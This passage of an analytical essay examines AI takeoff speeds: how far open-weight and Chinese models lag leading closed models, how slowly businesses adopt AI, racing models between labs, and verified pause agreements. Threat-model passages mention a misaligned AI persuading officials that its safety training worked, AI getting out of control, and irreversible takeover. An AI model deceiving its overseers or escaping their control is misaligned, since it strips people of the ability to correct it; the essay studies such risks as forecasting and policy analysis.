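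Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI estimates that they trailed closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and measured the time since the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. A closed model counted as clearly better if the open model beat it in fewer than 5% of resampled sets of scores. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average delay rose to six months.

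yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and counts from the release of the first closed model with at least the same score. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects and estimated a single ability score that it could compare with those of earlier American models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking. UK AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It then looked for earlier closed models with similar results. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a more recent figure for the lag, from Epoch AI's hacking index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a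 figure from a test in which models reason about photographs of furniture assembly.

| Source | What it compares | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open with closed, general index | January 2023–October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open with closed, general index | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 with closed, general index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
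| UK AISI | Open with closed, hacking | January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| UK AISI | Open with closed, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open with closed, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 with closed, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with American, general index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American, five subjects | April 2026 | About 8 months |

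Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the open–closed and Chinese–American delays are largely measurements of the same companies.

### Two months behind or eight

Estimates for a single model can differ as much as those in the table. The estimated delay for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, depends on who chose the tests. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, quotes DeepSeek's own estimate from the company's technical paper.

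| Basis for the comparison | Closed model used for comparison | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results that DeepSeek reported | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own estimate | Similar to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | 3–6 months |
| UK AISI's short hacking tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI's simulated network attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
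| CAISI's nine benchmarks | Similar to GPT-5 | About 8 months |

CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results, and some of the tests weren't public. Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, and the questions may end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8–10 months behind on private ones. Public benchmarks may therefore make followers look several months closer than they are.

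The measured delay also depends on which release it is counted from. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, above GPT-5 (150) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). It came out more than eight months after GPT-5 and five months after Gemini 3 Pro. Either gap is a reasonable measure of the delay, and the two differ most when the leaders improve in a few big steps.

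The size of the gap between Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the leading American models depends heavily on the task. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) judged that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding, which is programming the parts of a website that users see. Across the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and Sol on 19 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). A week after the announcement, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a much larger gap in hacking ability. K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 software flaws, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

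The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. That is plausible, since a model might copy a stronger model's usual answers without learning to solve the hardest problems. But the test didn't examine how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

Benchmarks can also overstate a delay. For example, UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. Some followers may care more about making a cheap model than the most capable one. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Claude run, a user could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model, which might be enough to get one success on tasks where it occasionally succeeds.

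### Whether delays shrink as progress speeds up

METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. If progress sped up that much across the industry, the toy model's predictions depend on whether catch-up also sped up. These predictions start from Epoch AI's average for the period up to October 2025.

| | Time lead | Capability gap |
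|---|---|---|
| Open models before the speed-up | 3 months | 7 points |
| Prediction if catch-up also doubles in speed | 1.5 months | 7 points |
| Eventual prediction if catch-up doesn't speed up | 3 months | 14 points |
| Measured, January–May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points |

The measurements don't fit either prediction. The time lead looks more as if catch-up didn't speed up, while the capability gap looks more as if it did. One likely reason is that progress on the index didn't double in speed. The earlier averages imply that a month of delay corresponded to about 2.3 points, and the 2026 averages imply 2 points. METR was studying one company and used other measures. Five months may also be too short for the gap to settle, and one big release can change an average over that period.

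UK AISI's results are more encouraging for followers. The midpoint of its estimates fell by about a third, from eight months to 5.5, while the hacking abilities of closed models were improving rapidly. If research speed doubled over that period, this would imply that *a* is about 0.5. But the newer estimate is based on two open models, and the closed models they matched came out no later than February 2026.

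In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September, GLM-5.3 could also build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. So an open model acquired this ability within about five months, even though the closed models had improved so suddenly. Barry puts the delay for GLM-5.3's overall hacking ability at 6–7 months, so there is no sign that the delay kept shrinking after UK AISI's study, though the tests are different.

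Press reports of a shrinking gap often give it as a percentage of a score, which is harder to interpret. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the Chinese shortfall fell from an average of 10–15% over the previous year to 6% in June 2026. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. Scores can converge because a test has become too easy. If the leader goes from 80% to 95% while the follower goes from 70% to 90%, the gap falls from 10 points to five, but the leader's odds of solving a task rise from 1.7 times the follower's to 2.1 times.

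The Council on Foreign Relations, however, says the real gap may be widening, and Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, has said much the same. Neither side has a strong case on present evidence. Most of these delays have stayed between three and ten months, which is weak evidence that a modest speed-up neither eliminates a time lead nor greatly lengthens it. We can infer much less from it about the tenfold or hundredfold speed-ups in many takeoff arguments.

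### When the best models stay inside

All these measurements leave out models that only their developers can test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources on internal debates at the two companies. These sources say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

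Developers were already delaying releases in 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August and released it seven months later, in March 2023. A rival that released an equal model a year after that would have been 12 months behind by release date. Its true lag would have been 19 months if it had released the model as soon as it was ready, but 12 months if it had also waited seven months. Release dates therefore understate the lag only when the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does.

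If the leaders stopped releasing their best models, the delay measured from public scores would eventually shrink, even if the real delay grew. Suppose the best open model is four months behind the best public closed model when the releases stop. If open developers keep their pace, they will match the last public closed model four months later. The measured delay will then be zero, even though the leaders have kept improving their private models.

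If the leader used its best model only internally, rivals would also catch up more slowly, because they couldn't distill the model or study its behavior. They would have to rely on rediscovery, staff moves, leaks and theft. If half of the catch-up rate *c* in the toy model came from access to the leader's models, losing that access would eventually double both the capability gap and the time lead, for example from six months to a year. The leader would also be the only developer able to use the model to speed up its research.

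This secrecy would cost the leaders sales, unless they found ways to sell what a model can do without selling general access to it. Mills describes one proposal, in which companies would offer products for businesses, science and mathematics while keeping their most advanced models to themselves. Rivals could still learn something from those products, though probably less than from the models themselves. Better security can also take time. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

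Secrecy might not hold rivals back for long. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, yet Z.ai had a model with similar abilities about five months later. This isn't a clean test of secrecy, because OpenAI had begun selling access to GPT-5.5 in April, and Z.ai could have learned from that model. It also shows that one company can't stop distillation alone if a competitor sells access to a model that is nearly as good.

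Leading developers also reveal a lot when they announce what their private models have done. When an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made using an unreleased version of Claude, every rival learned that such a model was possible, even if they didn't know how Anthropic had built it.

Two companies already have these powerful private models, so each must have built its own without buying access to the other's. Rivals with plenty of chips and good researchers can probably keep rediscovering what the leader finds. Smaller developers depend more on distillation, so they would lose most if the best models stayed private. Secrecy would therefore be more likely to leave a few companies far ahead of everyone else than to leave one far ahead of its closest rivals.

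## Whether the economy changes as fast as AI capabilities

Leading AI developers can use a new model in their own research before anyone else can buy it. Hospitals, builders and law firms need longer to start using AI, and longer still to reorganize their work around it. The economy could therefore change more slowly than AI capabilities do.

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes capability takeoff from economic takeoff, and each could be fast or slow, giving four possible combinations. Capability takeoff is fast if AI quickly goes from being significantly capable to far surpassing people. Economic takeoff is fast if AI quickly goes from adding about $5 trillion a year to world output to making the economy grow about ten times as fast as before.

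| | Fast economic takeoff | Slow economic takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast capability takeoff** | AI far surpasses people within months and soon transforms factories, weapons and medicine | AI far surpasses people within months, but laws and a shortage of machines keep it out of most work for decades |
| **Slow capability takeoff** | AI improves over many years, and most of its effects arrive together once it becomes cheap or legal enough to use | AI improves over many years, and businesses adopt it step by step |

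Davidson thinks a fast capability takeoff makes a fast economic takeoff more likely, but either could be faster than the other. If the obstacles to using AI take decades to overcome, the economy will take off more slowly than capabilities. If businesses adopt more advanced AI with less delay than earlier AI, the economy will take off faster than capabilities. In his extreme case, regulation prevents almost any economic effect until a misaligned AI suddenly takes over.

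For example, suppose AI becomes significantly capable in 2028 and far surpasses people in 2032.

| Delay before the 2028 AI changes the economy | Delay before the 2032 AI does | Effects appear in | Length of economic takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 years | 2033 and 2037 | 4 years |
| 5 years | 2 years | 2033 and 2034 | 1 year |
| 2 years | 8 years | 2030 and 2040 | 10 years |

If the delay between AI becoming capable of a task and businesses using it for that task stays the same, the economic takeoff starts later but doesn't take longer. So someone who expects a slow economic takeoff because businesses take years to adopt AI also has to explain why that delay won't shrink as AI improves. It might shrink because an AI that could do a whole job would need less help from people and could do much of the work of installing itself. It might grow if governments restrict more powerful AI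 more tightly.

A shortage of machines and buildings could also hold the economy back. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited mental work by AI would raise world output only about fourfold until technology improved or people built more equipment. He still expected growth to accelerate abruptly by historical standards. From 1100 to 1913, each doubling of world output took a third to a half as long as the one before. Davidson's best guess was that a couple of future doublings would each take only a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and he gave more than a 20% chance that one would take less than an eighth as long.

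### Losing control before output rises

Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic output is a poor measure of takeoff because people could lose control of AI, and with it most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, before growth speeds up. He calls this loss the point of no return. Better AI would cause both faster growth and loss of control, but the two might require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time.

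An AI might find it easier to win political or military power than to speed up the whole economy, which requires designing new products and building factories. At first, a misaligned AI might only need to persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI to themselves, so it would add little to world output.

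Cost is another reason the economy could change more slowly than AI capabilities. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government takes over the country's main computing centers and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. No company would use it to replace accountants, but a large government could afford the roughly $88 million needed to run one copy all year at human speed. The AI gets out of control, and growth then speeds up gradually enough to count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's output test. Price alone would be a temporary obstacle, though. If the price fell 13-fold a year, as Roodman found for recent AI, an hour of thought would cost about $59 after two years.

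Kokotajlo's opposite scenario has many projects, plenty of early accidents and widespread alarm, but new products take several years to reach the market. By the time they do, AI has become far more capable, and annual economic growth jumps from 3% to 300% with no period of 30% growth in between.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850. He admits that the comparison is loose. China and Japan were still independent in 1700, and the conquests had taken about two centuries. He also accepts that rapid growth could come years before the point of no return. His argument is a good reason not to wait for growth as a warning, but it doesn't rule out that growth will provide one.

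*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a forum post, makes the simpler objection that governments might keep AI out of housing and medicine, so very strong AI could exist without making everyone rich. Output statistics can also miss some of what AI does, because once a service becomes almost free, further growth in its use adds almost nothing to measured output.

Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slow to the extent that, before the point of no return, people have learned from smaller failures, many people are worried, AI systems differ from one another, several projects are close to the lead, and the world is already changing in strange ways. People do care about these conditions, but this definition includes the number of projects in takeoff speed, so nobody could use it to test whether the two are linked. Davidson keeps economic output as one measure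 because it is correlated with military power and technological progress. He agrees that it may not rise until long after AI becomes dangerous, so he tracks capabilities separately.

### AI as normal technology

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say the economy will change slowly even if AI capabilities advance rapidly. They compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects. Narayanan gives the timescale as "over decades" in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference.

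*Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's view, lists four steps between an advance in AI and its full effects. Researchers find a new way to train models, companies build products with it, people choose to use the products, and organizations and laws change to suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control still uses technology from the mid-20th century, even though the disadvantages of not modernizing it are obvious. In law, competition can cancel out the gains from AI. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write ten times as many documents, the case may not end any sooner.

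They also distinguish having access to AI from using it. ChatGPT had about 100 million users within two months of its launch, but only about 200 million a year later. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

These obstacles are strongest when an existing organization has to change its habits. A new company run mostly by AI wouldn't have habits to change, though it would still need permits, customers and equipment. A misaligned AI might ignore the permits. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That claim looks less secure now that METR has found progress at Anthropic speeding up, probably mostly because of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

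Narayanan and Kapoor regard their view and *AI 2027* as two coherent worldviews, and warn that mixing them may produce contradictions. This supports treating fast and slow takeoff as sets of claims that belong together. But their economic argument explicitly allows for rapid progress in capabilities, and they say that people can accept that argument without accepting their views on safety. By their own reasoning, superintelligence could emerge inside a company, as it does in *AI 2027*, while most businesses are still learning to use much weaker AI.

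AI researchers have also expected a long delay between capability and use. In a 2023 survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labor. This gap of 69 years was down from 104 in the previous survey. The answers vary by 10 to 15 years with the wording of the question, so they are weak evidence about how long the delay will be.

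### Who uses AI in 2026

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of them said that month that they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 this had risen to about 10%. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Because the question changed, answers from before and after aren't comparable. The latest figure is 25.0%, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

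The polling company Gallup asks US employees how often they use AI in their jobs, and Kemp (2026) reports its February figures in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a worldwide McKinsey survey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked 1,719 people whether AI had contributed to their organization's operating profit.

| Who answered yes | Earlier | Latest |
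|---|---|---|
| US businesses that use AI in any function | 18%, end of 2025 | 25.0%, reported December 2026 |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 50%, February 2026 | 53%, August 2026 |
| US employees who use AI at work daily | 13%, February 2026 | 16%, August 2026 |
| People whose organization gets some operating profit from AI | About the same, 2025 | 37%, May–June 2026 |

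If business use kept growing by seven percentage points a year, half of US businesses would use AI by mid-2030. But estimates of current use depend heavily on what the survey asks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from the end of 2025, which found that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of workers were at firms that used some kind of AI. Allen thinks firm size explains much of the difference, since large firms use AI more and employ most people. Yet when the Census Bureau weighted its own survey responses by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the figure rose only from 18% to 32%. Much of the remaining difference may come from what people count as using AI.

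Businesses used to overestimate how soon they would adopt AI. In late 2023, they expected the share using it to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a government study reported by TechInformed. The latest share is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier. This could be a small sign that delays are getting shorter, or businesses may have become more cautious in their predictions.

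AI hasn't yet changed most organizations much. In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI hadn't affected their total employment in the past six months. In the McKinsey survey, 80% of people who used AI in their jobs said it had made them more productive, but the share reporting any effect on their organization's profit hadn't grown in a year. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that one of the McKinsey authors thinks the limit is increasingly how much change an organization can absorb. This fits the normal-technology view. However, profits could stay flat even if AI made businesses much more productive, because competition might force them to pass the savings on to customers.

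The economic effects of building AI are easier to see. US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, which is 2.1% of GDP. Spread over four years, that increase would add about half a percentage point a year to GDP growth, before subtracting imported chips.

### A year of capabilities against a year of adoption

Capabilities grew much faster over about the same period. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The success rate rose more than 16-fold in 13 months, while the share of US businesses using AI rose by about two-fifths.

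This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Census Bureau counts a business the same way whether it uses AI to write an occasional slogan or to run its accounts department. Spending is a better guide to how much people use AI. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. That growth may not continue. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before.

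OpenAI and Anthropic now have combined revenue of roughly $100 billion a year, less than a tenth of 1% of world output. If that revenue tripled every year, it would pass $5 trillion, Davidson's starting point for an economic takeoff, in about three and a half years. Revenue may understate AI's contribution to output, since customers may gain much more than they pay.

So AI capabilities can rise sharply for a year without a similar rise in the number of businesses using AI. But no business could have reorganized around Fable 5.2 within a month of its release. If businesses need a year to make use of a new ability, adoption in late 2026 reflects the AI of late 2025, which failed nearly all the freelance projects. The adoption figures fit a one-year delay about as well as they fit decades of slow change.

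They also can't show how businesses would respond to AI that needs no supervision. Suppose a job has ten steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 35% of jobs, so someone has to check everything. At 99%, it completes 90% of jobs. A modest improvement at each step could then make AI worth using for a lot of work at once. This would matter less in nursing or construction, which the index doesn't cover, because automating that work would also require capable robots.

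### What slow adoption does to the other variables

Slow adoption of AI in factories and construction could hold back capabilities too, unless better software alone can keep AI improving. It could also leave developers with less revenue to pay for computing.

If a takeoff happened mostly in software, as in the fast scenario Cotra described for Planned Obsolescence, outsiders would see less of it. Officials who judge AI by jobs and growth might therefore start negotiating or writing rules too late.

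Slow adoption would also leave other companies and governments with weaker tools for catching up. Christiano's argument that the leader will face opponents with almost equally good AI depends on those opponents using it. If most of them don't, the leader has a larger advantage, even if it sells its models to everyone. In November 2026, a government agency still using the best agent from October 2025 could have completed one in 40 of the freelance projects, while the best new model could complete two in five. Close rivals that build their own AI wouldn't have this problem, so slow adoption might leave several developers far ahead of their governments without leaving one far ahead of the others.

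Slow adoption would also make the absence of rapid economic growth weaker evidence against a gradual takeoff. Suppose a forecaster thinks gradual and abrupt capability takeoffs are equally likely. She expects rapid growth to come before human-level AI in 90% of gradual takeoffs and 10% of abrupt ones. If human-level AI arrives without rapid growth, she should lower her probability of a gradual takeoff from 50% to 10%. But if adoption is so slow that rapid growth would come first in only 20% of gradual takeoffs and 5% of abrupt ones, she should lower it only to 46%. She would learn more from tests of the AI itself, if developers published the results.

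## Whether speed rules out coordination, and whether coordination sets the speed

Governments that wait for AI to show up in growth figures may have little time left to negotiate. Bostrom expects states to be less able to coordinate in a fast takeoff because time would be short.

But the length of a takeoff is partly a choice. Developers decide how many chips to put into research, and governments can limit that number, so an agreement could turn a fast takeoff into a slow one. Suppose that, without an agreement, takeoff is equally likely to be fast or slow, that states reach an agreement 20% of the time in either case, and that every agreement makes takeoff slow. Then a third of slow takeoffs would involve an agreement, and no fast ones would. Speed and coordination would be strongly correlated even though speed had no effect on the chance of agreeing.

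Both effects could be real, which is a reason to negotiate early. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports Anthropic's view that developers should agree on a way to pause development before AI can improve itself without people. For now, developers cannot confirm that their rivals have stopped, and no organization has the authority to order them to stop.

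### Why rivals hurry

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model the pressure to hurry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of skill, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing is 30%. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each of the other teams gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

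The table shows how much safety the winner chooses when each of *n* teams responds as well as it can to the others. The risks are for μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk with 2 teams | With 3 teams | With 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | μ ÷ (*ne*) | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Its own skill | Its skill ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*e*) | 33% | 50% | 67% |
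| Everyone's skill | Its lead in skill over the next team ÷ *e* | 42% | 53% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, because the best two are likely to be closer in skill, which leaves both little room for caution. There are exceptions when enmity is low. With μ = 1, *e* = 0.1 and teams that know only their own skill, adding a third team lowers the risk slightly, from 39.4% to 37.5%. The best of three teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two, so it has more room for caution.

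More surprisingly, knowing how rivals compare can add to the danger. A team that doesn't know where it stands may be cautious, but one that knows it is barely ahead will cut back on safety to stay there. This is a problem for arms control, because inspectors have to find out what each side can do. If an agreement collapsed, the rivals would go back to racing with better information about each other.

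The model doesn't include calendar time, so it can't be used to estimate how long a takeoff lasts. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds calendar time in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In Gan's version, three labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. When they race, they devote half of it to capabilities research, and takeoff lasts 18 months. A common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff would lengthen takeoff to 69 months. Gan set the model up to produce the 18-month figure, so only the 69-month figure is a result of the model.

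The labs race because each wants the prize for arriving first and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Competition for the prize explains most or about two-thirds of the extra risk, depending on how one separates the two causes. One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so all would slow to the coordinated pace without any agreement, and takeoff would be slower. In practice, labs publish later and less completely, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

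Foreign rivals are also the main problem with the 69-month takeoff. To achieve it, the labs would have to cut capability research to 0.06% of their computing power. *Agreements Have a Clock*, another of Gan's papers, finds that a foreign follower would overtake them after about 14 months.

### When an agreement has to exist

Gan's figures come largely from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The example uses three frontier companies, a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over, and, at full speed, 18 months between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. Regulation could reduce the takeover risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, which the group translates into a limit of roughly 1% risk per company per month. The group stresses that it is very uncertain about all of this.

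The 1% limit meets the 40% target only if takeoff doesn't last much longer than it would at full speed. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month reach a combined risk of 40% after 17 months and about 60% after 30. If takeoff took a year longer, the limit would have to be just under 0.6%, or half that with six companies.

Whether a slower takeoff is safer depends on where the danger comes from. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a model in use, which adds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which adds up with each step in capability. Slowing down leaves the danger from training unchanged and adds months of danger from use. In the worked example, Gan assumes that each source contributes half of the total danger. If a slowdown doubled the time spent at every level of capability and nobody learned anything from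 the extra time, the risk would rise from 75% to 87.5%.

So extra time helps only if people use it to make AI safer. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level by 64%. But Gan chose that figure to reproduce the AI Futures Project's 40% estimate, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

In the model, research also speeds up tenfold over the takeoff, on top of any gains from additional chips. The table below follows from the model's equations.

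| Months since takeoff began | Share of the capability range crossed | Share of the total danger already faced |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 3% |
| 12 | 29% | 11% |
| 15 | 49% | 24% |
| 17 | 75% | 52% |
| 18 | 100% | 100% |

In this 18-month takeoff, half of the capability range and three-quarters of the danger fall in the last three months. If an agreement takes a year to negotiate and has to be in force by month 15, talks must begin by month 3, when AI has crossed only 4% of the range. Officials who waited until AI was halfway through the range would have three months before the takeoff ended. A slow start is therefore a poor reason to postpone negotiations, even in a takeoff this long.

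The exact dates depend on assumptions about how research accelerates, and officials have no way to test whether AI is 49% of the way. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by tying its advice to a milestone. It would start slowing AI aggressively roughly when AI can fully automate coding, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether to start now. Starting early would give regulators practice, but it would mostly lengthen the period before takeoff rather than the takeoff itself.

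### A leader that spends its lead alone

The United States could slow down without an agreement as long as it stayed ahead. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

Catching up would take longer than the lead because followers copy. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy and has to rely on its own research. Let *u* be the progress a follower makes by copying, divided by the progress it makes through its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace and its own research doesn't speed up, *Agreements Have a Clock* gives

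catch-up time ÷ time lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

If a leader with a six-month lead stops, a follower that copies nothing catches up in six months. A follower that gets half of its progress from copying needs 8.3 months, and one that gets 80% from copying needs about 12. Copying helps a follower stay close, but a follower that depends on it is less able to overtake a leader that stops.

In the full model, halving the rate of copying through better security lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, for example by restricting chips, lengthens it to 13.5.

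In the worked example, a year's delay is barely enough to make the final AI safe. Gan calculates that without new safety research, the danger from that AI would be 57 times the permitted monthly level. If the lab used all its computing power for safety, it would need at least 17 months to reduce the danger to the permitted level. It has 30 months in total, 18 at full speed and 12 of delay, and also has to develop the AI in that time. If safety research were half as productive, the safety work alone would take 34 months.

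The number of projects matters here too, because all the leading American companies would have to slow down together to use the national lead. A company acting alone can use only its lead over the next American company, and that lead was sometimes as short as two weeks in late 2025 and early 2026.

There is also disagreement about when to use the time. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest and AI can help with safety research. That makes sense if the leader is the only source of danger. But when Gan adds a foreign rival that keeps racing, a monthly limit on risk raises the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down just as its AI becomes most capable and the rival catches up. Requiring researchers to use older models raises it to 87%. Spreading the delay across the takeoff, with companies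 using 70% of their computing power for customers, 25% for safety and 5% for capabilities, lowers the risk from 80% to 41%.

### A verified agreement between states

The AI Futures Project's main proposal is an agreement between the United States and China, set out in July 2026 in a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. The project describes the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments make a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, says in Axios' *First look* that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

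The plan would change much more than speed. Companies in several countries would advance together and publish everything except their models' trained parameters. Inspectors would count chips and check data centers. The plan combines slow takeoff, many projects, easy transfer and close coordination by design, so it isn't evidence that these things tend to occur together. A reader of the announcement doubted that the combination would last, arguing that any US government worried enough to make such a deal would probably also take over the AI companies.

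Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that in the scenario, America makes only good choices, while other countries try to thwart it whenever they have a reason to. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told the blog that he wanted a minimum standard for judging other plans.

An agreement can allow a longer pause than a leader could take alone, because the rival stops too. The table gives Gan's estimates of the risk of a catastrophe anywhere in the world if safety research continues during the pause.

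| | If the danger ends when the first country finishes | If each country remains dangerous until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both countries pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The first column assumes that the winner can stop the other country's AI from causing a disaster, which comes close to assuming a decisive strategic advantage. Without that assumption, even a two-year joint pause leaves the risk very high, because the follower does less safety research and still has to complete its own takeoff. An agreement that also makes the follower match the leader's safety research is more valuable to both countries.

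Each country might still cheat. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to a country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. A country does better by keeping the agreement if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32%, since at 32% the expected value of cheating is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1, or about 2.5. For a follower, "in time" means before it catches up with the leader's paused AI.

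That deadline gets shorter if computing power keeps growing. In this example, a follower that cheats at the start of a pause would need 12 months to catch up. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though neither country's AI has improved. Inspectors therefore have to work faster as the pause goes on. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost means the countries can't agree at all.

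Gan invented the payoffs and costs, so these dates are not forecasts. But the pause in *AI 2040* lasts five years, which is a long time for chips to accumulate.

An agreement is even harder to enforce between close rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But a small lead also gives both sides a reason to want an agreement, because neither can safely pause alone.

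### A pause that makes the next takeoff faster

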